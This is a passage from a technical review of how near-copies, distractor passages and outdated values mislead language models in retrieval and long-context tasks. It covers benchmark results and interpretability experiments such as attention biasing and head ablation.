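One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A misleading passage mentioned a common but false belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B named that film even though the correct passage was also in the prompt. It answered correctly when the misleading passage was replaced with one about other Willie Nelson songs in films. Both of these passages were on the same topic as the question, but only the misleading one contained an answer to the question. This error is harder to excuse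 than Gemma's because the misleading passage itself states that the wrong answer is false, so the model had no need to guess.

Amiraz and colleagues compared the scores across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' rankings of passages were moderately similar, with a rank correlation between two models' scores that ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 and averaged 0.62. But the score for a given passage can differ widely between models. The false belief about the song scored 0.97 to 1.00 in the three models with 3 billion parameters, 0.31 to 0.44 in those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 in the largest. Amiraz and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the correlation very high and arguing that the distracting effect is mostly a property of the passage.

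To measure how much distractors reduce accuracy, the researchers paired the evidence with either a weak distractor (a distracting effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). The table shows each model's accuracy on Natural Questions with the evidence alone, and the percentage points it lost with a distractor added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Accuracy with evidence only (%) | Lost to a hard distractor | Lost to a weak distractor |
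|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 11.5 | 5.4 |

A single hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. These prompts contain only two passages, so length can't be the main cause. The largest model had the smallest drop from a hard distractor, but Llama-3.1-8B's was only slightly larger.

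This result doesn't fit the softmax account neatly, because the distracting effect is measured with no evidence in the prompt, so the passage has nothing to take weight from. A high value means that the model treats the passage as an answer even without competition. Such passages may also match the question's query closely and therefore draw weight away when the evidence is present, or the readout may turn their content into an answer too easily, whatever weight they get. Comparing the distracting effect with margins measured inside the same model would help separate these possibilities, but Amiraz and colleagues report only behaviour.

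### Better search brings in harder distractors

A passage that looks like an answer but isn't one can mislead both a search program and the model that reads its results. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They compared the word-matching formula BM25 with BGE, which compares vectors made from the question and the passages. They also tested each with a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first 25 results.

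The table shows the share of questions with at least one hard distractor among the top results, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The last column is Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy when given the top five results in random order.

| Search method | Hard distractor in top 5 (%) | Hard distractor in top 10 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37 | 51 | 51.0 |
| BM25 and reranker | 49 | 60 | 59.8 |
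| BGE | 50 | 63 | 68.4 |
| BGE and reranker | 53 | 66 | 71.0 |

Better search methods find the evidence more often, and accuracy rises overall, but they also bring in more hard distractors, which make the gain smaller.

For more than 60% of questions, the retrievers' top ten results included a hard distractor. The paper concludes that these passages degrade accuracy on those questions, but the model may still answer many of them correctly. In a controlled test with five passages, replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 6 points when the distractor was in the middle and about 7 when it was last, next to the question. Arranging real search results to exploit this small difference didn't beat a random order, probably because the evidence and the hard distractors both tend to rank near the top.

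Some of the measured distraction also comes from unclear questions. For example, the reference answer to the question of when the United States last hosted the Olympics is 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City. Given a hard distractor about the Summer Games, Qwen replied that the country last hosted the Summer Olympics in 1996, which is true but was scored as an error.

### When the evidence shares few words with the question

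The margin depends on the evidence's score as well as the distractor's. In the earlier example, evidence that scored 10 above each of a thousand filler tokens kept 96% of the weight. If it scored only 4 above the same tokens, it would keep 5%. Ordinary text could therefore take most of the weight if the evidence matched the question poorly.

*NOLIMA* (2025) tests models on questions that share as few words as possible with the evidence. For example, the evidence may place a character's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question may ask which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short prompts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and ten of the twelve models tested fell below half of their short-prompt scores. Scores fell much less when the question and the evidence had words in common.

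GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-prompt score up to 8,000 tokens. Adding one irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword ("Dresden" in the example) reduced that limit to 1,000 tokens. The sentence contained no rival answer, so ambiguity can't explain the drop.

Shared words did far more harm here than shared surnames did in the record study. The margin may explain why. The record about Stannis Baratheon contains his full name, so it matches the question better than a record about Robert Baratheon does. In *NOLIMA*, the distractor contains the keyword and the evidence doesn't. A distractor's resemblance to the question matters most when the distractor matches a part of the question that the evidence doesn't.

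*NOLIMA* scores only the answers, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the benchmark to prompts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the evidence as well. Some of its prompts contain a second planted sentence, which either agrees with general knowledge or contradicts it.

### Can random passages help?

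*The Power of Noise* (2024), by Cuconasu, Trappolini and others, started a dispute by treating random passages separately from passages that relate to the question but lack the answer. Later papers describe its findings differently. In one, Cuconasu and colleagues write that related passages lowered answer quality and random ones did not affect it. Luo and colleagues cite the original paper for the stronger claim that some off-topic documents can help.

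A benefit from random passages would be hard to explain with the softmax formula. If the existing scores stay the same, adding a random passage lowers the weights of the evidence and its competitors by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change. Random passages would have to help in another way, for example by moving the evidence to a position that the model favours.

Recent results give little evidence that adding random documents helps. Luo and colleagues also tested their three models with only the source document, which gives a baseline.

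| Model | Source only (%) | With two random documents (%) | With four random documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 70.7 |

The only gain, for GPT-5-mini with two documents, is one more correct answer out of 270. The other five changes are losses of 1.1 to 3.7 points. Luo and colleagues drew their random documents from the distractors for other questions, so a few may have been related to the source by chance, and they still want to test documents that are certainly unrelated. The weak distractors that Amiraz and colleagues used didn't raise accuracy in any of the seven models, though they weren't random either.

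The number of passages and the model used may explain part of the disagreement. Two or four random documents had little effect, whereas the thousand or so random passages in Gao and colleagues' experiments lowered accuracy sharply in some cases and not at all in others. For current models, the evidence suggests that random text is harmless in small amounts but sometimes harmful in large ones.

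## Do large and reasoning models still confuse near-copies?

Most of the attention measurements so far come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest models run on their makers' servers, so outsiders see only the answers and must infer the cause of an error. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 rarely failed simple lookups among 300 records, so such tests reveal little. Tests that give one key many successive values are harder. They also avoid the ambiguity of the secret-code experiments, because the order of the statements determines which value is correct.

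### The last of many values

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer", then asked for the last value of every key. The stream covered 46 keys in random order, with 3 to 400 values per key. Each earlier value for a key is an outdated rival to the last one. Accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. With 400 updates per key, the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one in the next size group scored zero.

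The softmax formula predicts a similar curve if the chance of a right answer equals the evidence's weight. With $n$ old values that all trail the current one by a margin $m$,

$$w_E = \frac{1}{1 + ne^{-m}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log n - m}}$$

The weight follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $\log n$, and the middle of the curve is almost straight. The weight falls from 90% to 10% as $n$ grows 81-fold, and a larger margin shifts the curve to the right. Larger models might therefore do better because their margins are larger.

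Two variations fit the formula less well. When all the updates to a key came in one block, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold and then collapsed, although the number of old values was the same. In the other, Wang and Sun kept the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and changed only how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two keys, but its accuracy was less than 5% when asked about 46. Asking about more keys doesn't add old values for a head that looks up one key, so competition among those values can't explain the drop. Wang and Sun attribute it to a limited capacity like human working memory, but they don't identify a mechanism.

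Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a key raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates. The errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Of four models with both a reasoning and an ordinary version, only one did better with reasoning, and the reasoning versions ran out of output space at about 100 updates or fewer. These tests ended in May 2025, so they don't cover models from the past year.

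### First value or last value?

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream, with 3 to 300 values per key, but asked for either the first value or the last. Across the 39 models that completed every level, average accuracy fell from 94% with three values to 25% with 300 on the first value, and from 94% to 3% on the last. All 39 scored lower overall on the last value than on the first.

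Both questions use the same prompts and the same number of rivals, so the number of rivals alone doesn't determine the error rate. The difference may arise because a language model computes each token's key only from the text up to that token. The key of the first value can therefore encode that no other value came before it, but the key of the last value can't encode that none will follow. To find the last value, heads have to rely on position, and rotary position codes don't always favour the nearer of two similar tokens.

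Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early values benefit from attention sinks, but they did not measure attention and acknowledge that their explanations are unconfirmed. Their suggestion is unlikely to be right, because sinks form on the first few tokens of the whole prompt and pass on little content, whereas the first values of the 46 keys are spread over many tokens.

Chattaraj and Raj's other conclusions are less secure. They report that model size explains 49% of the variation in scores on the first value but only 6% on the last. But they had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and they give GPT-5-nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5. Wang and Sun used 30 open models whose sizes are public and found that larger models were less affected by old values.

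They also conclude that reasoning helps with the first value but not the last. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 186.4 on the first value and 22.0 on the last. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale, and its maximum is about 188. A model would score 22.0 if it were always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more. Such a sudden and complete failure looks more like a misread instruction, or a fault in collecting the answers, than competition for attention. The entry for Llama-3.2-3B also looks faulty, since its accuracy is 0% on the first of three values and 76% on the first of 300.

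In runs with 200 or more values, accuracy on the last value was usually either above 85% or below 5%. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to a winner-take-all contest in attention. But each run covered 46 keys with separate sets of rivals, so separate contests should have produced a mixture of right and wrong answers within each run. A cause that affects the whole run, such as how the model interprets the question, fits the results better.

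Some models did well on both questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on the first value and 170.3 on the last. GPT-5 scored 186.4 on the first but 99.2 on the last.

### Which old value comes back?

The two studies differ on which old value the models return. In Wang and Sun's tests, after few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last update. As updates accumulated, the wrong answers shifted towards the earliest values, and the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Chattaraj and Raj found nearly the reverse. With three values per key, the models tended to return old values from early in the list, and with more values the average position of the returned old values moved towards the middle. Values that had never appeared made up only 0.2% of the errors.

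Guo and colleagues' results agree with Wang and Sun's for short histories. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly returned one of them in 54 cases, and it was the more recent one every time. With eight old values, the most recent one accounted for 44% of such errors, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. GPT-4o made seven errors with 64 old values, and each time it returned one of the two most recent.

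Part of the disagreement may arise because Chattaraj and Raj pooled errors from 54 models. Most models made few errors with three values, so a few weak models could have produced most of those errors. Random choice among the old values would also produce an average position in the middle of a long list. The softmax formula is consistent with any of these patterns because it doesn't determine which old value has the highest score.

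### One question at a time

Guo and colleagues asked newer models about a single key. Each of their 36 dialogues had 384 exchanges in which an identifier, such as a meeting room or storage bin, took 256 old values before its current one. A later message repeated one of the old values and said it was obsolete. In the control version, neutral text replaced the old values.

| Model | Current value | Old value | Correct without old values |
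|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one sentence of reasoning | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-4o, one sentence of reasoning | 4 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

GPT-4o's errors are good evidence that near-copies themselves cause wrong answers, because the dialogue makes clear which value is current and the model had no trouble with the control version. The three newer models made almost none of these errors. They also reasoned at much greater length, so the improvement could come from sharper attention, from checking candidates one by one, or from both.

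GPT-5 got a perfect score here but a middling one in the test with 46 keys. Llama 4 Maverick also did better with two keys than with 46, which suggests that much of the collapse in the earlier tests came from asking for many values at once.

Some apparent confusion also disappears with clearer wording. In 600 shorter dialogues about preferences, GPT-4o gave an old value 19% of the time when a user mentioned that value again shortly before the question. A reader could reasonably take the repetition as a renewed preference. When the user said that the earlier choice was no longer current, GPT-4o never gave an old value, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 98.5%.

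Guo and colleagues also tested decisions that depend on changing requirements, such as booking a venue after the budget and the number of guests have changed. Four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the remaining cases, the answer was cut off, missing or badly formatted, and none contained a clearly wrong decision.

### Logs of 2,048 operations

Newer models do fail when each update depends on earlier ones. In another test by Guo and colleagues, a log lists the contents of 16 slots in a warehouse or a software release system, followed by 2,048 operations. Each operation cycles the contents of two, three or four slots and counts only if the log marks it as a committed production operation. The model has to name the item that ends up in one slot.

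GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 18, wrong on 13, and reached its output limit of 128,000 tokens on the other 9. Both were right on all 40 when given the final contents of the slots instead of the history.

All 13 of Opus's wrong answers were items that had been in the slot earlier, but this is weak evidence that Opus confused the current value with old ones, because almost any wrong answer would be an earlier item. Judging from a trace that Opus wrote for one log, a slot's contents change roughly 280 times. There are only 16 items, so nearly all of them will have been in the slot at some point.

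Slips in a long calculation could explain the scores without any confusion between old and current values. Whenever it finished, Opus traced the slot backwards through the log, and one wrong step usually ruins such a trace. Over 280 steps, an error rate of 0.2% per step would leave about 57% of the traces correct, close to the 18 of 31 that Opus got right. A rate of 0.5% would leave about 25%, close to Sol's result. In one documented failure, Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then stayed at slot 8 when the next operation should have taken it to slot 14.

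However, every step of the trace is a lookup among near-copies. The model has to search hundreds of lines in the same format for the latest committed operation that names a given slot. Guo and colleagues have some evidence that this lookup matters. In a pilot test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four logs, but it solved all four when the researchers removed the operations that did not affect the answer. It also solved all four when they kept those operations but marked them as cancelled, which kept the log long and left the chain of necessary steps intact. A larger version of this test stopped when the researchers' credit ran out, but all 18 answers received by then were correct.

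Sol completed the same chains once the competing lines were cancelled, so the number of steps can't be the whole difficulty. Cancelling those lines also makes the task easier in another way, because each remaining active line is the next step. The result therefore shows that the difficulty lies in selecting the right lines, but doesn't show that attention weight is responsible.

The task may also be harder when lines depend on other lines far away. With logs of 1,024 lines, Opus was right on 16 of 17 when each operation took effect where it appeared, and on 12 of 17 when some operations needed a later line to confirm them. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

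### Distractors and longer reasoning

Reasoning gives a model more chances both to find the evidence and to follow a distractor. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven existing tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use, then ran seven models from 2025 on them. The distractors were random documents, unrelated chat histories, or "hard negatives", which are passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

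They report that hard negatives cut scores by 30 to 81%. These figures rely on the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The largest loss, in an 8-billion-parameter model, owes much to one tool-use test where the score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Ordinary averages of the eleven scores give smaller losses:

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
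| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Hard negatives lower scores the most on average, but the effect varies greatly between models. On MultihopRAG, where a model combines facts from several news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84 to 33, while gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77 to 72. Gemini lost less than 5 points on competition mathematics, but those problems contain no separate evidence passage, so losses there have little to do with near-copies of the evidence.

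Lee and colleagues then sorted the distractors into five groups by their similarity to the question. When the distractors were more similar, the models reasoned for longer and were right less often. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the amount of text alone does not explain the extra reasoning. But the groups combined all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar group was probably mostly hard negatives, whose misleading content may matter as much as their similarity.

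The same researchers measured attention in one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant statistics added, such as the probability that a cat and a dog have certain weights. The model attended much more to the added text when its answer was wrong. As in Liu's trials, the direction of cause is uncertain. Attention to the statistics may have caused the errors, but a model that had already started calculating with those numbers would also have to attend to them.

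### Eight near-identical requests

MRCR, a test that OpenAI publishes, provides the clearest record of progress. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a long artificial conversation that contains several similar requests. The model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the second poem about tapirs. The other replies are near-copies, so the model can identify the right one only by its place in the order.

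GPT-5 already scored 95.2% with two such requests in 128,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats. The hardest version has eight requests in up to a million tokens. For that version, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Research & Development World, and those of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from the vendor blog CodingFleet. OpenAI reported the last two scores itself, in *GPT-6 Astra*.

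| Model | Length in tokens | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 1M | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1M | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512K to 1M | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512K to 1M | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 512K to 1M | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512K to 1M | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512K to 1M | 96.3 |

All these models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2026. Scores near the maximum length have risen from under 20% to over 96% in about a year, though Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. OpenAI lists no Claude or Gemini scores for comparison. It has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

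GPT-6 Astra no longer has much trouble with eight near-copies, even in a very long prompt. We can't tell from the score whether its attention heads separate the replies clearly or whether its reasoning corrects for heads that don't. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so the model may have tried many times to find the right reply before it answered.

A high MRCR score also doesn't guarantee success when a task needs hundreds of lookups in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on MRCR inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, yet it failed on 31 of the 40 operation logs, each at most about 52,000 tokens long. Guo and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra on those logs.

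## Does shifting attention to the evidence correct the answer?

In an open model, researchers can change a head's attention, rerun the same prompt and see whether the answer changes. This test can help establish whether attention to the wrong text causes errors or only accompanies them, which the correlations that Liu and Lee and colleagues measured could not.

Attention can correlate with errors even when changing it does little to correct them. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but the models often said no when X was false. In all ten, the claim received more attention when the answer was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. When the researchers lowered the attention scores from the answer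 to the claim, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 63.2% to 64.1% in Qwen3.5-9B, and the other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

Telling the models not to check facts worked far better, raising average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". In most of these models, the extra attention therefore looks more like a by-product of fact-checking than the cause of the error, though changing every head at once is a crude test.

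### Four ways to look inside

Guo and colleagues combine four methods in their study of old and current values.

- A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read a fact, such as the current value, from a model's internal vectors. It can establish that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.
- *Component replacement*, or patching, copies part of the computation from a run that succeeds into a run that fails. If the answer improves, that part matters.
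- *Head removal* deletes the output of chosen heads. Removing random heads provides a comparison.
- *Attention biasing* adds a number to chosen attention scores before softmax. A bias of minus infinity blocks attention to a token completely.

### The current value stays readable

In the simplest task, the prompt assigns a variable several values in turn, among unrelated lines, and Qwen2.5-7B has to give the latest one. With two old values, accuracy was 91% in prompts of 20 lines and 70% in prompts of 80 lines. With eight, it was 51% and 38%. Without old values, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at the same lengths, so longer prompts lowered accuracy only when they contained old values.

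Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were different values from the prompt. Choosing at random among nine values would be right 11% of the time, so Qwen uses the order of the lines, but unreliably.

The probes and attention measurements come from a separate set of 1,200 dialogues, in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. Qwen gave the current value in 471 of them and an old one in 589. For each head, Guo and colleagues computed the old values' share of the attention mass at the position where the answer begins:

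$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

This share, averaged over heads and adjusted for prompt length, was 19.4 percentage points higher when Qwen gave an old value than when it was right (95% confidence interval 17.9 to 21.0). In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, and the interval included zero. An average over all heads can hide a large change in the few that matter, so the Llama result doesn't rule out an effect in those heads.

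Qwen's gap is also hard to interpret. Half the dialogues repeat an old value near the end, in a sentence such as "I am still thinking about vegan when I compare options". These dialogues produced 507 of the 589 old-value answers but only 75 of the 471 correct ones. The prompts that led to old-value answers therefore differ in content from those that led to correct ones, and the adjustment accounts only for prompt length. Repeating a value probably increases the model's attention to it whether or not the model then errs.

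Ambiguous wording accounts for many of these errors, as it did for GPT-4o's. When Guo and colleagues reworded the repeated mention to say that it was an earlier choice and no longer current, Qwen gave the old value in 25.5% of those dialogues, down from 84.8%. The remaining errors are harder to attribute to ambiguity.

A better-matched comparison sets each updated dialogue against one of the same length with no conflicting update. Attention shifted towards old values in all five models with reliable controls, even when the answer was right. Four of the five almost never gave an old value in this test. A rival value can evidently gain attention without becoming the answer, as we would expect if the readout compares the support for each value.

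The probe reads the final layer's vector at the answer position and chooses among 21 possible values. On old-value errors, it gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. When trained on shuffled labels, it gave the current value only 3.2 to 6.4%. Across all dialogues, the probe picked the current value 91.2% of the time in Qwen, while Qwen answered correctly in only 39%.

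Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, so some heads must have carried information about the current value to the answer position. This counts against the simplest version of the softmax account, in which the evidence gets too little weight for its content to reach that position. It fits a version in which both values arrive and the wrong one has more support. However, the probe was trained on dialogues built to the same pattern, so it may rely on cues that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

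### Replacing keys and removing heads

For the replacement tests, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and built a counterpart for each that it answered correctly. The counterpart has the same values on the same lines, but the earlier assignments belong to a different variable, so they no longer compete. Let $g$ be the model's output score for the current value minus its score for the old one. The recovery from copying a component into the failed run is

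$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

A value of 100 restores the successful gap, and a negative value pushes the model further towards the old answer.

| Component copied from the successful run | Mean recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2 |
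| Key of the current assignment | −21.3 |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1 |
| Query at the final position | 11.2 |

The most direct support for the softmax account comes from replacing the keys of the old assignments. This changes how well those lines match the query without changing the content they pass on, and it closes about half the gap. The model also seems to choose between values late in the network, since copying states from earlier in the network has no effect.

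The surprising negative result for the current assignment's key is likely because this line is the variable's first assignment in the counterpart, so its key lacks any sign that it replaces an earlier value. If so, Qwen does mark the current value as an update in the failed run, but too weakly to overcome the competition.

Guo and colleagues then tested Pythia-160M, which has only 144 heads, so they could remove each one in turn. They used one set of examples to find the heads that promote old values. Removing those heads corrected 38.4% of 73 other errors. Removing random sets of the same size from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, though the best set corrected nearly 30%. Removing heads that favour the current value turned only 4% of correct answers into old values, compared with 3% for random heads.

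Two heads in Pythia's layer 8 illustrate the mechanism. The margin is the current assignment's attention score minus the highest score among the old assignments. The last measurement is how strongly the current assignment's value vector supports its own token over the best alternative, before it is multiplied by the attention weight.

| Head | Measurement | Correct answers | Old-value answers |
|---|---|---|---|
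| Head 10 | Margin | 1.70 | −0.26 |
| Head 10 | Attention weight on the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Head 10 | Support in the value vector | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Head 2 | Margin | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| Head 2 | Attention weight on the current value | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Head 2 | Support in the value vector | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When the model answers wrongly, the margins turn negative and the weights fall, while the content available from the current assignment hardly changes. This is almost exactly what the softmax account predicts. Replacing selected inputs from earlier layers to head 2's key closed 75% of the gap in answer scores, while replacing random inputs closed 6%.

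A repaired margin doesn't necessarily last. In another Pythia test, copying the update's key from a successful run corrected 93% of failures when the question came straight after the update. It corrected only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came between them. That mention has its own key, which the repair doesn't change.

The head-by-head evidence is strongest in Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards that fails far more often than larger ones. It gave old values in 129 of 144 trials of this kind, while Qwen2.5-7B did so in one of 72.

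### Adding a bias to the scores

The most direct test of control over the answer raises the scores of tokens that state the current value by $\beta$ and lowers those of tokens that state old values by the same amount:

$$s'_j = \begin{cases} s_j + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ states the current value} \\ s_j - \beta & \text{if } j \text{ states an old value} \\ s_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

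This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention mass by $e^{2\beta}$. Guo and colleagues apply it to selected heads at the last position of the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. In the adaptive version, the bias depends on the prompt. If $\delta$ is the logarithm of the existing ratio and $m$ is the target, then

$$\beta = \min\left(8, \max\left(0, \frac{m-\delta}{2}\right)\right)$$

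Suppose a head puts 0.20 of its weight on the current value, 0.60 on old values and 0.20 on everything else. Here $\delta$ is −1.10, so a target of 4 requires a bias of 2.55. The new weights are 0.91, 0.02 and 0.07, and the current value has 55 times the weight of the old ones. If the ratio already meets the target, the bias is zero.

A rule-based program finds the current and old values using the known sentence patterns in the dialogues. The researchers chose heads and settings on 240 dialogues and tested them on the other 960. For comparison, they inserted a written reminder of the current value before the question.

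| Model | Type of bias | Accuracy before (%) | With bias (%) | With reminder (%) | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adaptive | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 407 of 455 |
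| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 | 13 of 491 |

The adaptive bias corrected 84 to 95% of old-value errors and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. A general disturbance is unlikely to explain these corrections. Biasing random tokens changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and biasing random heads lowered it. Reversing the bias lowered accuracy by up to 28 points.

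In Qwen2.5-14B, where shifting attention failed to correct the answer, the researchers had picked the eight heads whose attention differed most between wrong and right answers. Those heads' attention tracked the error well, but changing it had almost no effect on the error. For the adaptive versions, the researchers instead picked heads where a small change in the bias would most improve the score of the current value. The comparison isn't clean, since Qwen2.5-14B also had a fixed bias and fewer heads than the adaptive versions. But its bias of 2 still multiplied the ratio of current to old attention by 55, so too small a shift in attention can't easily explain the failure.

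### Does a successful correction reveal the cause?

The program that sets the bias already identifies the right value, so it could answer the question by itself, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is therefore strong evidence that attention in certain heads can control the answer, but weaker evidence that a loss of attention caused the original errors.

A model might interpret "I am still thinking about vegan" as a renewed preference. Its early layers would then mark "vegan" as the current value, which would lead later heads to attend to that word. Biasing attention towards the other value would correct the answer even though the error began in the early layers. The dialogues in this test keep the original, ambiguous wording, so some of the corrected errors may have arisen this way.

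In the same paper, Guo and colleagues also changed Qwen's and Llama's final-layer vectors in a direction, taken from the probe, that favoured the known current value. On dialogues the models had failed, this change produced the right answer more often than a random change of the same size, by 35.5 percentage points in Qwen and 70.5 in Llama. It did not repair attention in earlier layers, so an error can be corrected somewhere other than where it started.

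Replacing the old assignments' keys gives better evidence about the cause than forcing attention onto a known answer, because it changes those keys only as much as renaming the variable would. It closes about half the gap in Qwen, so there may be other causes too.

The written reminder worked better than the bias in all three Qwen models and in Mistral, and worse in both Llama models and Gemma. Its successes are consistent with the softmax account, since stating the right value a second time adds to the attention mass that supports that value. Its failures are harder to explain. Stating the right value just before the question was evidently not enough for Llama-3.1-8B, which still got about a third of the dialogues wrong, whereas the bias brought its accuracy to 88.6%.

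Applying the bias also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it to explain the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made on long operation logs.

### Blocking attention to distractors

Blocking attention to the distractors requires knowing which parts of the prompt are irrelevant, but not where the right answer is. *Back to the Question*, by Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, did this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. Each question was about one image, and the prompt included five others. In most of the tests, the researchers had screened these five images to make sure they couldn't supply an answer.

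They tried each block on 2,323 questions that the model had answered correctly with the relevant image alone but incorrectly with the distractors, and on 4,118 that it had answered correctly both times. The table gives the results of blocking connections in the middle layers, 9 to 17.

| Blocked connection | Broken answers repaired | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| From distractor images to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
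| From distractor images to the text after them | 47% | 5% |
| From distractor images to the final position only | 3% | 2% |
| From all earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the path from distractors to text corrected about 1,090 wrong answers and made about 200 correct ones wrong. This is good causal evidence that attention to distractors produces many of the errors, since the block doesn't point the model to the answer. The small effect at the final position suggests that the interference happens earlier, while the model processes the question. Measurements taken only from a prompt's last token, as in Liu's trials, could miss it.

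Telling the model which image to use helped much less. With five distractors, average accuracy fell by 13.1 points, and naming the relevant image recovered only 2.3 of them. On one benchmark, the model picked the right image 99.4% of the time when asked, but the share of questions it answered correctly under every ordering of the options fell from 70.7% to 36.4%.

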